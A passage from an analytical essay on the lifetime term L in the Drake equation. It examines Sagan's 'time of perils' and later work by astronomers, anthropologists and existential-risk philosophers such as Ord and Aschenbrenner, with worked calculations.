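Making the later risk five times as high cuts the mean lifetime to about a fifth of its value. Each additional century of danger at first reduces it by about a fifth, and these reductions compound, so if the dangerous period lasts 3,000 years, the mean lifetime is little more than three times what it would be if the danger never ended. The estimate therefore depends as much on the dangerous period lasting only a few centuries, as Sagan expected, as on the safety he expected afterwards.

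The second row uses his own rate for civilization-threatening impacts, one every 200,000 years. If such impacts are fatal, a society that cannot deflect asteroids faces a risk of at least 0.05 percent per century, even if it has solved all its political problems. To reach the 0.01 percent in the first row, it would have to go into space.

Settling other worlds could also lower the risk, even if people became no wiser. If six self-sufficient worlds each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be 0.2⁶, or about 0.006 percent. This calculation fails if one disaster could destroy every world. A 1 percent chance per century of a war that did so would limit the average lifetime to about 10,000 years, however many worlds people had settled. Sagan acknowledged that people in space would have the advantage in any serious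 dispute with those on Earth, because they would be protecting it from asteroids.

### Civilizations and teenagers

This arithmetic does not require civilizations to mature, but Sagan continued to describe survival as growing up. *Pale Blue Dot* describes a spacefaring species as leaving its cradle, and on the last page its remote descendants look back on a perilous infancy. Readers may find the comparison with growing up reassuring, because most teenagers survive and become more sensible.

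In *The Developmental Narrative and Space as Salvation*, published in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, Mix (2025) objects that biology does not support this story. Genes shaped by natural selection guide an individual animal along a fairly fixed path from embryo to adult. A tadpole that never becomes a frog has failed to complete its development. A species has no such path and no final adult form to reach. It changes as its members adapt to their surroundings, and it may split into several species. Mix describes how, during the twentieth century, biologists abandoned the idea that evolution is a climb toward higher forms.

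Mix argues that Sagan had to combine individual development, evolution, and social change to present humanity with a single choice between growing up and dying. Development gave his story a direction, and evolution gave it an immense span of time, but societies, which are neither organisms nor species, make the decisions about war and exploration.

The criticism applies better to Sagan's metaphors than to his passage on the time of perils, which leaves the outcome open and says that some civilizations perish. As Mix acknowledges, Sagan had warned in lectures in 1985 against imposing the human or animal life cycle on the cosmos. Mix also overstates Sagan's confidence by attributing to him the belief that we will travel faster than light within a century or two. Sagan wrote that we might approach the speed of light in a few centuries, then added that it might take millennia. Still, he allowed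 only one path that avoids extinction, and he used the language of growth to make it seem natural.

Mix adds that if species did develop as individuals do, they should also grow old and die. This is a serious problem for using the comparison to predict a long future, because a person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years in middle and old age rather than staying low after adolescence. Suppose the risk in the example fell to 0.01 percent per century after the time of perils, but then doubled every thousand years. The survivors would last about 8,600 more years on average instead of a million, and the mean lifetime of all civilizations would be about 4,700 years.

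The lifetimes of biological families in the fossil record roughly fit the constant hazard rate that Kipping and colleagues assumed, so they don't support the idea that a family's extinction risk falls in adulthood or rises in old age. A technological civilization might be different, but then biology can't be the reason for expecting its risk to change with age.

The growth of knowledge is a more plausible basis for the story. In another *Zygon* article, *Carl Sagan as a Theorist of Religion*, Halverson contrasts Sagan with nineteenth-century scholars who ranked whole peoples as more or less advanced. Sagan based his scheme on the knowledge that humanity as a whole had accumulated, such as Darwin's theory of evolution. Knowledge accumulates without a genetic programme. But its growth explains how a civilization enters the time of perils better than how it leaves, since Sagan himself held that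 power can grow without wisdom.

Sagan's best defence against Mix is to drop the comparison with growing up and keep the claim about risk. A ship crossing a minefield becomes much safer when it reaches open water, even though it hasn't matured. A civilization's hazard rate could likewise fall if it dismantled its worst weapons, found reliable defences or spread to other worlds. Neither old age nor the history of evolutionary theory counts against that possibility.

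Without the comparison, however, we no longer have a reason to expect the risk to fall. Parents can expect a reckless sixteen-year-old to become more careful because they know of many others who did, but nobody knows of any civilization that has passed through a time of perils.

Even discovering many old civilizations would not be enough to show that civilizations become safer as they age. Suppose half of all civilizations face a constant 20 percent risk of destruction per century, and the other half face a constant 0.01 percent risk because they never built dangerous weapons. The average risk among surviving civilizations falls from 10 percent per century at the start to about 2 percent after a thousand years and about 0.03 percent after three thousand. It falls because the dangerous civilizations die out, leaving those that were safe all along, like the survivors in Sagan's optimistic case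 of 1974. An astronomer who saw only the averages might conclude that civilizations usually mature, which would falsely reassure a society of the dangerous kind.

Anyone who expects our own risk to fall must therefore say what will lower it. Sagan named restraint and space settlement. He could point to the ban on CFCs as an example of restraint, though CFCs had cheap substitutes and few uses in war. He had no example of settlement, since nobody has yet built a community that could survive without the Earth.

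## What later research can say about L, 1998 to 2026

Drake, von Hoerner and Sagan all estimated L without data on how long civilizations last. Later researchers looked for such data in the history of states on Earth and in the failure of searches for other civilizations. Theorists also worked out what different patterns of survival would imply. That work cannot measure L, but it shows which findings would be relevant to it.

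### Sixty civilizations

The American science writer Michael Shermer (2002) argued in *Why ET Hasn't Called* that L was the one term in the Drake equation for which human history supplies plenty of data, and that astronomers had overlooked this source. Published estimates of L ranged from 10 years to 10 million. He therefore compiled the durations of 60 civilizations, counting up to the present for those that had not ended. His list included Babylonia, eight dynasties of Egypt, the Roman Republic and Empire, nine dynasties and two republics of China, and six modern states of Europe and America. The 60 civilizations had lasted a total of 25,234 years, an average of 420.6 years each. The 28 since the fall of Rome averaged 304.5 years.

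Shermer's values for the first six factors multiply to 0.008 new communicating civilizations per year, or one every 125 years. An L of 420.6 years gives an N of 3.36, and the modern average gives 2.44. An L of 50,000 years, the mean of the estimates he had found, would give an N of 400. He concluded that short lifetimes explain much of why we have not heard from other civilizations.

His averages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. For a state that still exists, the duration so far is only a minimum, which lowers the modern average most. A state founded in 1776 could have lasted no more than 226 years by 2002, however stable it was. The averages also depend on what counts as one civilization. China accounts for 11 of the 60 entries, and counting it once would replace 11 short durations with one of more than 2,000 years.

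A more basic problem is that L concerns societies that can communicate between stars, and most of Shermer's ended long before radio. Adrian Schubert, a reader commenting on the column, pointed out that we haven't observed the complete lifetime of even one radio-using civilization. Another reader, Dave Blythe, added that later civilizations will inherit the knowledge of radio from earlier ones. Gertz similarly notes that people went on keeping cattle and making pots after the Babylonian Empire fell. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after 69 years, but astronomers in Russia and Armenia kept their radio telescopes.

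Shermer's result changes greatly if later societies inherit radio from fallen ones. If states last 420.6 years on average and each collapse has a one in ten chance of ending radio on its planet for good, radio lasts 4,206 years on average. If the chance is one in a hundred, radio lasts 42,060 years and N is 336, close to the figures Shermer wanted to replace. The Greeks lost writing for several centuries after their Bronze Age palaces fell, but that loss was regional, and we can't use regional losses to estimate how often a whole planet would lose the ability to build a transmitter.

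### What anthropologists made of L

In *“L” on Earth* (2005), Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto, considered whether cases from Earth can support real generalizations or serve only to "shore up a priori beliefs" about whether a search will succeed. She thought the recurring patterns archaeologists were finding in how societies emerge and collapse might have some value. But she thought communicating civilizations could differ so much from any on Earth that our history would be irrelevant.

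Human history illustrates her worry about prior beliefs. A pessimist can point to states, which last a few centuries. An optimist can point to writing, which is about 5,000 years old, or to farming, which is about twice as old and shows no sign of ending. Our species is some 300,000 years old. All of these durations come from the same history, and the choice among them determines the estimate of L.

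Denning (2006), in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, distinguished between writers who openly use a particular society as a model and those who carry over general assumptions about civilization. Shermer did the first, and von Hoerner did the second when he supposed that rivalry and the wish for comfort drive technology everywhere. Denning's 2005 paper gives another example. Speculation that extraterrestrial intelligence will live in machines had tended to raise estimates of L, and she suspected that the higher estimates rested on untested ideas about why human societies fail. Machines might do better if societies fail because people are quarrelsome, but they could fail in the same way if the cause is that societies exhaust their resources.

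Garry Chick, an American anthropologist, reviewed the estimates made since 1961 in his chapter *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L*. He concluded that we have no idea what L should be and little idea how to estimate it. He also analysed lists of threats to human existence, drawn up by various people and organizations, to find the variables that might determine L. Such lists can show which dangers someone estimating L should consider. However, they record what people worry about, like the guesses Drake collected from his audiences, and how often a danger appears on them does not measure how likely it is.

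Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes computer simulations by Blanco and her co-authors of ten possible futures for a civilization that began on Earth, with both collapse and recovery. Over a simulated thousand years, the civilization was technologically active for between about 38 and 100 percent of its lifespan. If a real civilization were active for only 38 percent of its existence, its detectable years would fall by a factor of 2.6, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in L. Collapse matters much more if it is final, and a thousand-year simulation is little help in estimating lifetimes of a million years.

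### A long life and a short window

In *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* (2004), Ćirković accepted much of Sagan's picture. He thought it reasonable that a civilization that overcame its "childhood troubles", such as nuclear war, and began to settle space could last for millions or even billions of years. But he doubted that we could communicate with such a civilization. He cited an estimate that Earth-like planets elsewhere are on average 1.8 billion years older than ours. Even one billion years ago, the simplest multicellular creatures had not yet appeared on Earth.

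Ćirković therefore defined a "communication window", which opens when a civilization develops the technology to communicate and closes when it dies or advances beyond any method we could detect. He called the window's share of the civilization's total lifetime ξ (xi) and replaced L in the equation with ξL.

In Sagan's optimistic estimate of 1974, one civilization in a hundred lasted a billion years, and N was a million. If the rest lasted ten years each and we could detect the long-lived ones only during their first 10,000 years, the average detection window would be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 110 years. We could then detect only about 11 civilizations, although a million would still exist. Nobody knows whether long-lived civilizations do become undetectable to us.

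Ćirković also objected to the assumption that civilizations arise at a steady rate. He considered a galaxy in which gamma-ray bursts, explosions that might sterilize planets over great distances, were frequent until a billion years ago. In his example, complex life develops on one suitable planet in a million before that date and on nine in ten afterwards. Averaging the two periods and putting the result into the Drake equation gives less than a tenth of the correct present number. Even if civilizations could last ten billion years, almost none would have had time to grow old. Such a galaxy might therefore be quiet for reasons unrelated to self-destruction.

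### Civilizations that never end

The American astrobiologist David Grinspoon went further than Sagan. In his 2003 book *Lonely Planets*, he suggested that some civilizations might overcome every threat to their survival and become effectively immortal. He proposed replacing L with the fraction of civilizations that do so, multiplied by the time over which they have been accumulating. The equation becomes

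N = Γ × f × T

where Γ is the birth rate, as before, f is the immortal fraction and T is the time since the first ones appeared. If one arises per decade, one in a hundred becomes immortal and T is ten billion years, N is 10 million. Sagan reached the same number in *Cosmos*.

The number of immortal civilizations never levels off, because new ones keep appearing and none die out. Astronomers can estimate T in Grinspoon's version roughly from the ages of stars and planets, but f is as unknown as L was. The formula also overestimates the number of civilizations if they face even a small risk of extinction. If that risk were one in 100 million per year, they would last 100 million years on average and their number would level off at 100,000, a hundredth of what the formula predicts.

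### An average over a thousand species

Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, and Woodruff Sullivan, an astronomer at the University of Washington, wanted to study L for its bearing on Earth. Shostak (2009), an astronomer who works on radio searches, had already argued that L matters to us apart from those searches, because it concerns whether our species or culture can hope for a long future. In *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, Frank and Sullivan (2013) dropped the requirement that a species use radio and asked for the average lifetime of species with energy-intensive technology, including those already extinct.

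They first checked that there should be enough such species for a meaningful average. They wanted a sample of 1,000, which they expected to give a statistical error of about 3 percent. They calculated that the nearest hundredth of the observable universe, by radius, would have produced that many even if only about one habitable planet in a million billion ever produced one. We could never survey these species, and most may be long dead. The calculation only shows that the question of how long such species usually last need not be about humanity alone.

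However, a sample of 1,000 is too small if a few very long lives dominate the average. If one species in a hundred lasts a billion years, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, give or take three, so its average is uncertain by about 30 percent. If only one in a million lasts that long, most samples contain none and their averages are far too low.

To explore how species might fare, Frank and Sullivan proposed simulating their histories with equations for population and resources. Their first illustration resembles a standard model of predators and prey. With P for the population, and E for a renewable energy source such as a forest, it is

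dE/dt = bE(1 − E/K) − aEP

dP/dt = caEP − dP

The resource regrows at rate b up to a maximum K, and the population consumes it at a rate set by a. Energy is converted into population growth by a factor c, and d is the rate at which the population declines without energy. If c × a × K is less than d, the population dies out even when the resource is plentiful. Otherwise the population settles, perhaps after several booms and crashes, at a level the resource can support.

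In this simple form, a species either dies out because its planet cannot support it or lasts indefinitely. A finite lifetime has to come from something else, such as fuel running out, climate damage or war. Frank and Sullivan presented the equations as a toy model and listed the climate among the subjects to study next. Their approach could show which combinations of planet and behaviour are dangerous, but estimating an average L would also require knowing how common those combinations are. The kind of war that worried Sagan is also much harder to model than a forest.

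Frank and Sullivan later set L aside and asked whether another technological civilization had ever existed anywhere. They calculated how unlikely civilization would have to be for us to be the only one in the history of the observable universe. A newspaper published Frank's article on the result as "Yes, There Have Been Aliens", a more certain title than he intended, according to Centauri Dreams' *Toward An Archaeology of Exo-Civilizations* (2018). *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) counts humanity as a case and concludes that the chance of a suitable planet ever producing a technological civilization should exceed about 2.5 in a trillion trillion. If the chance were lower, even one civilization in the observable universe would be very surprising.

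The same paper extends the method to civilizations active now, which sets a minimum for the product of birth rate and lifetime. This constraint is very weak because it applies to the whole observable universe. The paper also treats our existence as an observation that could have turned out negative, although nobody could have observed a universe with no civilizations.

### Why the oldest signs dominate

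If astronomers find a technosignature, it will probably be one that lasts a very long time. Balbi and Ćirković showed this by simulating a million technosignatures scattered within 1,000 light years of Earth. They gave each a random starting date in the past ten billion years and a random duration of up to a billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Then they kept only those whose signals could be reaching us now. A signal arriving today from 1,000 light years away left its source 1,000 years ago, so we cannot detect a source at that distance that ended before then.

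Nearly all the technosignatures that passed this test lasted at least about a million years, and the median age was over 100 million. If each technosignature lasts 1,000 years, about ten million must have appeared in that volume over the galaxy's history for one to be detectable now, which is comparable to the number of stars there. The number needed falls to 10,000 if each lasts a million years, and to ten if each lasts a billion.

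Balbi and Ćirković also constructed an example in which a civilization's risk of ending changes with age. It rises for the first 1,000 years, stays constant until 10,000 and then declines. Their formulas imply these risks:

| Age in years | Risk of ending, per year |
|---|---|
| just under 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| just over 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2 million |

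The median lifetime in this example is about 800 years, but more than one civilization in a hundred lasts over a million years. The example quantifies Sagan's time of perils, except that a new civilization is fairly safe at first and becomes more dangerous to itself over its first thousand years. If one planetary system in a thousand had ever produced such a civilization, at least one sign should be detectable within 1,000 light years.

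Balbi and Ćirković did not offer these figures as a prediction. They justified the falling risk partly by noting that the longer technologies and ideas have lasted, the longer they tend to last. That pattern can arise simply because the fragile ones disappear first. The simulation counted signs of technology rather than civilizations, so the long durations might also be those of abandoned machines.

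### What silence limits

Searches have so far found no accepted sign of another civilization. Suppose this shows that the galaxy has, on average, fewer than one other communicating civilization. Then N, the product of the birth rate Γ and the lifetime L, must be less than 1. If civilizations arise once a decade, as Sagan thought, L must be less than 10 years, but if they arise once in a million years, L only has to be less than a million years. The lack of detections is therefore consistent both with civilizations that perish almost at once and with civilizations that outlast most species on Earth.

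Even these limits are somewhat too strict. If the average number of other civilizations is one, there will be none about 37 percent of the time. An astronomer who had searched the entire galaxy and found nothing could say with 95 percent confidence only that the average is below three, which makes each limit three times as long.

Sagan argued in 1978 that if a thorough search failed, the most likely reason would be that societies destroy themselves. We can test his inference with four simplified cases. Civilizations arise either once a decade or once in a billion years, and they last either ten years or ten million on average. The table shows the chance that a perfect search would find nobody in each case. It also shows how probable each case becomes after such a search finds nobody, for someone who began with no opinion about how often civilizations arise and for someone who was 90 percent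 sure that they arise often. Both began by thinking short and long lifetimes equally likely.

| Civilizations are | Chance of finding nobody | Probability afterwards, no opinion at first | Probability afterwards, 90% sure they arise often |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequent and long-lived | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| frequent and short-lived | 37% | 16% | 62% |
| rare and long-lived | 99% | 42% | 19% |
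| rare and short-lived | almost 100% | 42% | 19% |

For the person with no opinion, the probability of short lives rises only from 50 to 58 percent, while the probability that civilizations are rare rises from 50 to 84 percent. For the person who was sure that civilizations arise often, the probability of short lives rises to 81 percent. Sagan reasoned correctly from his premises, but his conclusion depended mostly on the premise that civilizations arise often.

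### The Great Filter

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson broadened the problem in an essay titled "The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?" He listed the steps from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads visibly among the stars, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals. No one seems to have completed every step, so at least one must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this barrier the Great Filter. According to Gertz, pessimists think it is ahead of us, while optimists think we have already passed it.

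Gertz's figure for the galaxy is about 300 million Earth-like planets. If none of the others has produced a civilization that spread visibly, the chance that such a planet does so is probably less than one in 100 million. The improbable steps might all be behind us, or perhaps one planet in 1,000 reaches our stage and fewer than one in 100,000 of those go on to spread. Hanson concluded that the easier the early steps turn out to be, the worse our prospects probably are. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would rule out the origin of life as one of the improbable steps behind us.

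However, a filter in our future would not necessarily be extinction. Hanson's last step is expansion, and a civilization that stayed stable at home for a billion years would not have reached it. His argument therefore gives even less direct information about L than radio silence does. It is useful mainly because it draws attention to the early steps, which Sagan had little reason to dwell on because he set most of their probabilities near 1.

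Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018) that the apparent absence of other civilizations may not need explaining. They objected to multiplying single best guesses and illustrated the error with an imaginary formula of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the formula predicts 100 civilizations, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average prediction is still 100, yet the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of the time because several factors happen to be small together.

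The real uncertainties are far wider, especially about how easily life begins. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord included them, they found a probability between 53 and 99.6 percent that we are alone in the galaxy. They allowed L to range from 100 years to ten billion years, so they did not reach this result by assuming that civilizations die early.

Their approach also shows how silence should affect an estimate of L. When two quantities are uncertain and their product turns out to be smaller than expected, we should mostly lower our estimate of the more uncertain one. Suppose our uncertainty about the birth rate is about ten orders of magnitude in either direction, our uncertainty about L is about two, and both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Evidence that lowers the best estimate of N to a tenth would then lower the best estimate of L by less than 9 percent, and almost all the reduction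 would fall on the birth rate. Someone who considers the origin of life well understood would lower L further, but expert opinion varies too widely to give much support for such confidence.

### The limit of 5,000 years

Two physicists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran have nevertheless inferred a short lifetime from the lack of detected signals. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) put the upper limit at about 5,000 years. They assumed that the galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each remains habitable for five billion years, and that each produces a technological civilization exactly once. On these assumptions, one civilization arises every 5,000 years on average. If there is on average no more than one at a time, counting our own, L can be no more than 5,000 years.

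Rahvar and Rouhani called these assumptions optimistic and described the result as a constraint, not a prediction. The limit is inversely proportional to the assumed rate at which civilizations arise. They considered anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, and that range alone moves the limit from 50,000 years to 500. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produces a technological civilization, a million planets give a limit of five million years. They assumed that all of them do because, in their view, evolution tends toward greater complexity, so intelligence and then industry eventually follow. Biologists dispute that tendency, and the estimate of how long it takes is based on the Earth alone.

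Rahvar and Rouhani's later reasoning also weakens the case for this number. They estimated that two civilizations existing at the same time would need lifetimes of 100,000 years or more to find each other, and they accepted that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are fully consistent with the silence. On that reasoning, the silence is evidence against long lifetimes only above about 100,000 years, even if every habitable planet produces a civilization.

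They made one clear mistake in the other direction, claiming that signals from any civilization that broadcast during the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now. We see each star at a single moment in its past, so we can easily miss a short-lived civilization. If a society 1,000 light years away broadcast only between 50,000 and 49,000 years ago, its last signal passed the Earth 48,000 years ago. The rule that Balbi and Ćirković used in their simulation avoids this error.

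### How much have we heard?

All these limits assume that we would have noticed other civilizations if they existed. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) uses a deliberately simple model of signals crossing the whole galaxy and concludes that more than about a thousand communicating civilizations are unlikely, unless they arise much less often than once a year. It too limits the birth rate multiplied by the years of transmission. In *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, Bertolami (2025) estimates that a searcher typically needs a couple of decades per star, so a systematic search of about a hundred stars might take a few thousand years. If he is right, a civilization would have to last that long to complete even a modest search.

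Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculated how surprising the silence so far is. They assumed that humanity has been able to receive signals for 65 years and that nobody can detect a civilization more than 500 light years away. In their model, each habitable planet passes through four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age") and can fall back to an earlier one. The length of each stage varies randomly around an average. A planet counts as a contact if its Space Age overlaps with our 65 years of listening, after allowing for signal travel time.

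In their main example, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, primitive life takes four billion years to become intelligent, and the Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average. The chance that we would have received a signal by now is then about 23 percent. It falls to 5.5 percent if signals reach only 300 light years, and to 0.2 percent if they reach only 100. So a galaxy full of life and fairly long-lived civilizations would probably have seemed as quiet to us as an empty one.

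Spahn and Teufl then ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of settings and examined those in which the chance of contact was 5 percent or less. Short Space Ages were common among these combinations, but so were slow origins of life, slow evolution and frequent extinctions. The combinations did not fall into separate groups that would point to one explanation. In this model, the silence is compatible with a short L but does not favour it over the other causes.

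Their random runs allowed the average Space Age to last only 10 to 10,000 years, which excludes the survivors of millions or billions of years on which Sagan's optimistic estimates depend. By their formula for the density of stars, there are about two million stars within 500 light years. If one star in 100,000 had a civilization, as Sagan calculated, about 21 civilizations would be within that distance. If all of them had been transmitting continuously in every direction, strongly enough for us to notice, we should have heard at least one. The silence is strong evidence against a million beacons of that kind in the galaxy, but there could still be a million old civilizations that do not broadcast.

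## How writers on existential risk took up the picture, 2002 to 2022

Sagan applied his idea of a time of perils to many planets, and from about 2002 philosophers and economists writing about existential risk applied much the same idea to humanity alone. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The story is harder to support for a single civilization. Sagan's argument required only that a few civilizations out of many survive, but anyone who says that humanity is passing through a time of perils needs a reason to expect the risk to humanity to fall.

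The comparison of humanity to an adolescent combines four claims: that humanity is young, that its power has outrun its wisdom, that its wisdom will catch up, and that the danger will then end. Someone could accept the first two and reject the others.

### Bostrom's other kind of maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition in 2002. In a 2013 paper, he sorted existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, his term for having nearly all physically attainable technological capability. Humanity might go extinct before reaching it, stagnate forever far below it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects.

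A tyranny with complete control over nature would be technologically mature by Bostrom's definition, because his maturity, unlike Sagan's, does not require wisdom. His definition does not draw on Sagan's metaphor. The last two catastrophes on his list happen to civilizations that have reached technological maturity, so reaching it does not by itself end the danger.

Bostrom was also concerned with how well a civilization fares, which L does not measure. He would probably count the slow degeneration on von Hoerner's list as an existential catastrophe, although it adds thousands of years to L. A worldwide tyranny that kept its transmitters running for a billion years would raise L much further. Astronomers who detected its signals would learn that a civilization can last, but not whether its people lived well.

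### Parfit on the next few centuries

In a brief remark near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, wrote that we live during the hinge of history, and that if we act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. He described the same limited period of danger as Sagan, and gave it about the same length as Sagan had in *Pale Blue Dot*, though he did not mention Sagan there or compare humanity to a young person.

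Parfit made wisdom a condition of survival but gave no reason to expect that people will meet it. He didn't need one, because he was explaining why our choices matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he had argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent, since it would also prevent all later history. Like Sagan, he thought the danger could end because our descendants could spread to other parts of the galaxy.

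### Aschenbrenner's model of growth and safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, credited both Sagan and Parfit with the idea of a time of perils and built an economic model of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner was then at Columbia University. In his model, people produce two kinds of goods. Consumption goods make life pleasant but bring dangerous technology with them, and safety goods, such as arms treaties and laboratory protection, reduce the danger. With C for total consumption and H for total safety goods, the hazard rate is

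δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here k is a constant, ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β (beta) measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If society always devotes the same share of its resources to safety, both kinds of goods grow together, and the risk rises if ε is larger than β and falls if it is smaller. Suppose ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. When both kinds of goods increase tenfold, the risk rises by about 26 percent. To keep the risk from rising, people would have to produce about 22 times as many safety goods as before.

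Aschenbrenner's main result is that people may choose to do this as they grow richer. Another purchase adds little to the life of someone who already has a great deal, but death would still cost that person everything. In the model, the value of being alive, measured against consumption, is

ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

where c is consumption per person, ū reflects how good life is at best, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. (This γ has nothing to do with the birth rate Γ in the Drake equation.) If γ is 2, the expression becomes ūc − 1, which keeps rising as people get richer. They therefore move workers and scientists out of consumption and into safety. If consumption raises risk only moderately faster than safety lowers it, the hazard rate can first climb and then fall toward zero. If the gap is too large and research brings quickly diminishing returns, no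 amount of spending on safety can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

This explanation of why the danger would end is more detailed than Sagan's or Parfit's, and it does not require wisdom. The people in the model are impatient and disregard future generations, but they pay for safety because they do not want to die.

In the model, lasting survival is possible if and only if the hazard rates for all future years add up to a finite total. A constant rate of 1 percent a year adds up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If the rate starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a hundredth of its value each year, the total is about 1, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 37 percent.

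One doubt about the model is that it has a single representative person who pays for safety and enjoys all of the benefit. A real government that gives up a weapon bears the whole burden, shares the benefit with every other country, and may fall behind a rival. The United States was already one of the richest countries when it built its largest nuclear arsenal. It has since grown richer and cut that arsenal, as the model would predict, but the end of the Cold War is a better explanation. The formula also leaves out risks from activities that have little effect on the world's total consumption. For example, a small group could engineer a dangerous pathogen.

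Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, revised the argument and called the rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern that economists have proposed for income and pollution. They concluded that faster technological development typically makes a catastrophe less likely in the long run, even if it raises the risk for a while. One reason is that humanity spends less time at each level of technology. If a level carries a small constant risk each year, passing through it in 50 years instead of 100 roughly halves the total risk from that level. The second reason is that richer people with more to look forward to will sacrifice more for safety. The first reason is much weaker if faster development causes accidents.

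### Ord's sixteen-year-old

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew openly on Sagan in *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020). He used the passage about the time of perils from *Pale Blue Dot* as the epigraph to his first chapter. On the next page he wrote of "our time of perils", applying to humanity alone an idea that Sagan had applied to many planets. He dated the period from the first atomic test in July 1945, named it the Precipice, and expected it to last no more than a few centuries.

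Ord compared humanity's age with the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. He took humanity to be 200,000 years old, so if a million years were an 80-year life, humanity would be 16, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". A review in The Irish Times quotes another passage, in which he calls humanity "akin to an adolescent" whose wisdom and self-control lag behind its physical abilities. Ord also noted that humanity, unlike a teenager, has nobody to restrain it. His example was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (February 2020), he urged academics to help humanity reach maturity.

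Ord argued most fully for the claim that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, who did not know whether war had begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the flotilla's other three submarines, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Ord attributed this outcome to luck.

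Ord cites moral progress as evidence that wisdom might catch up. Over the past few centuries, people have recognized the rights of women, children, foreigners and minorities, and become less accepting of violence. Sagan had described the same widening of loyalties in 1973. But Ord also wrote that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Both can be true if kindness and foresight are different things, but then progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the other. For example, several of the countries that extended rights most during the twentieth century also built nuclear arsenals.

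Ord thought humanity would probably survive because people "will rise to" the challenge. He argued that since human action causes the greatest risks, human action can address them. That is true, but it may require many people to act together, just as no driver can end a traffic jam alone. He also warned that defeatism could be self-fulfilling, which is a good reason to keep trying but hardly evidence that the effort will succeed.

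Ord argued that the period must be short because humanity cannot survive many centuries at a high level of risk, and so will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. At a constant risk of 10 percent per century, for instance, a civilization has less than a 50 percent chance of lasting seven centuries. The reasoning is sound, but it does not help predict whether the period will end in safety or destruction.

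He called the good ending existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, explains that the yearly risk need not be zero, but can be extremely low and roughly stable or keep trending downward. A downward trend is not quite enough, because the risk can keep falling forever but too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the hundredth year of a dangerous period, 1 in 1,000 in the thousandth, and so on. Only about 1 percent of the civilizations that enter the hundredth year will still exist after the ten-thousandth. Aschenbrenner's condition, that the yearly risks add up to a finite total, rules out such cases.

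Ord wanted lasting institutions to keep the risk low. His strategy, quoted in *What is existential security?*, is to reach existential security, then spend a long time reflecting on what future to aim for, then pursue it. This order makes it easier to believe that people will become wise enough in time, because they would at first need only enough caution and cooperation to avoid destroying themselves, and could leave deeper questions for later. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while disagreeing about most other things.

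### MacAskill's teenager

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, used three main metaphors in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The first was "humanity as an imprudent teenager". He introduced it without mentioning Sagan and used it to make a different point, that a teenager's careless decision can have effects that last for decades because most of the teenager's life is still to come.

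MacAskill wrote in the book about risks he took with his own life when he was young. He now considers them foolish because his death "wasn't sufficiently unlikely", even though he wasn't likely to die. The same reasoning applies to humanity whether or not it ever becomes wiser or safer, because it only requires that a great deal could be lost.

MacAskill (2022) wrote that "Humanity, today, is in its adolescence" in *What is longtermism?*, an article for the BBC. In a longer extract, Hot Air's *What is longtermism and why does it matter?* (2022), he adds that to mature as a species we need to embrace longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This is advice rather than a forecast, and it leaves open whether people who accepted it would be safer, since they could still misjudge a danger or distrust one another.

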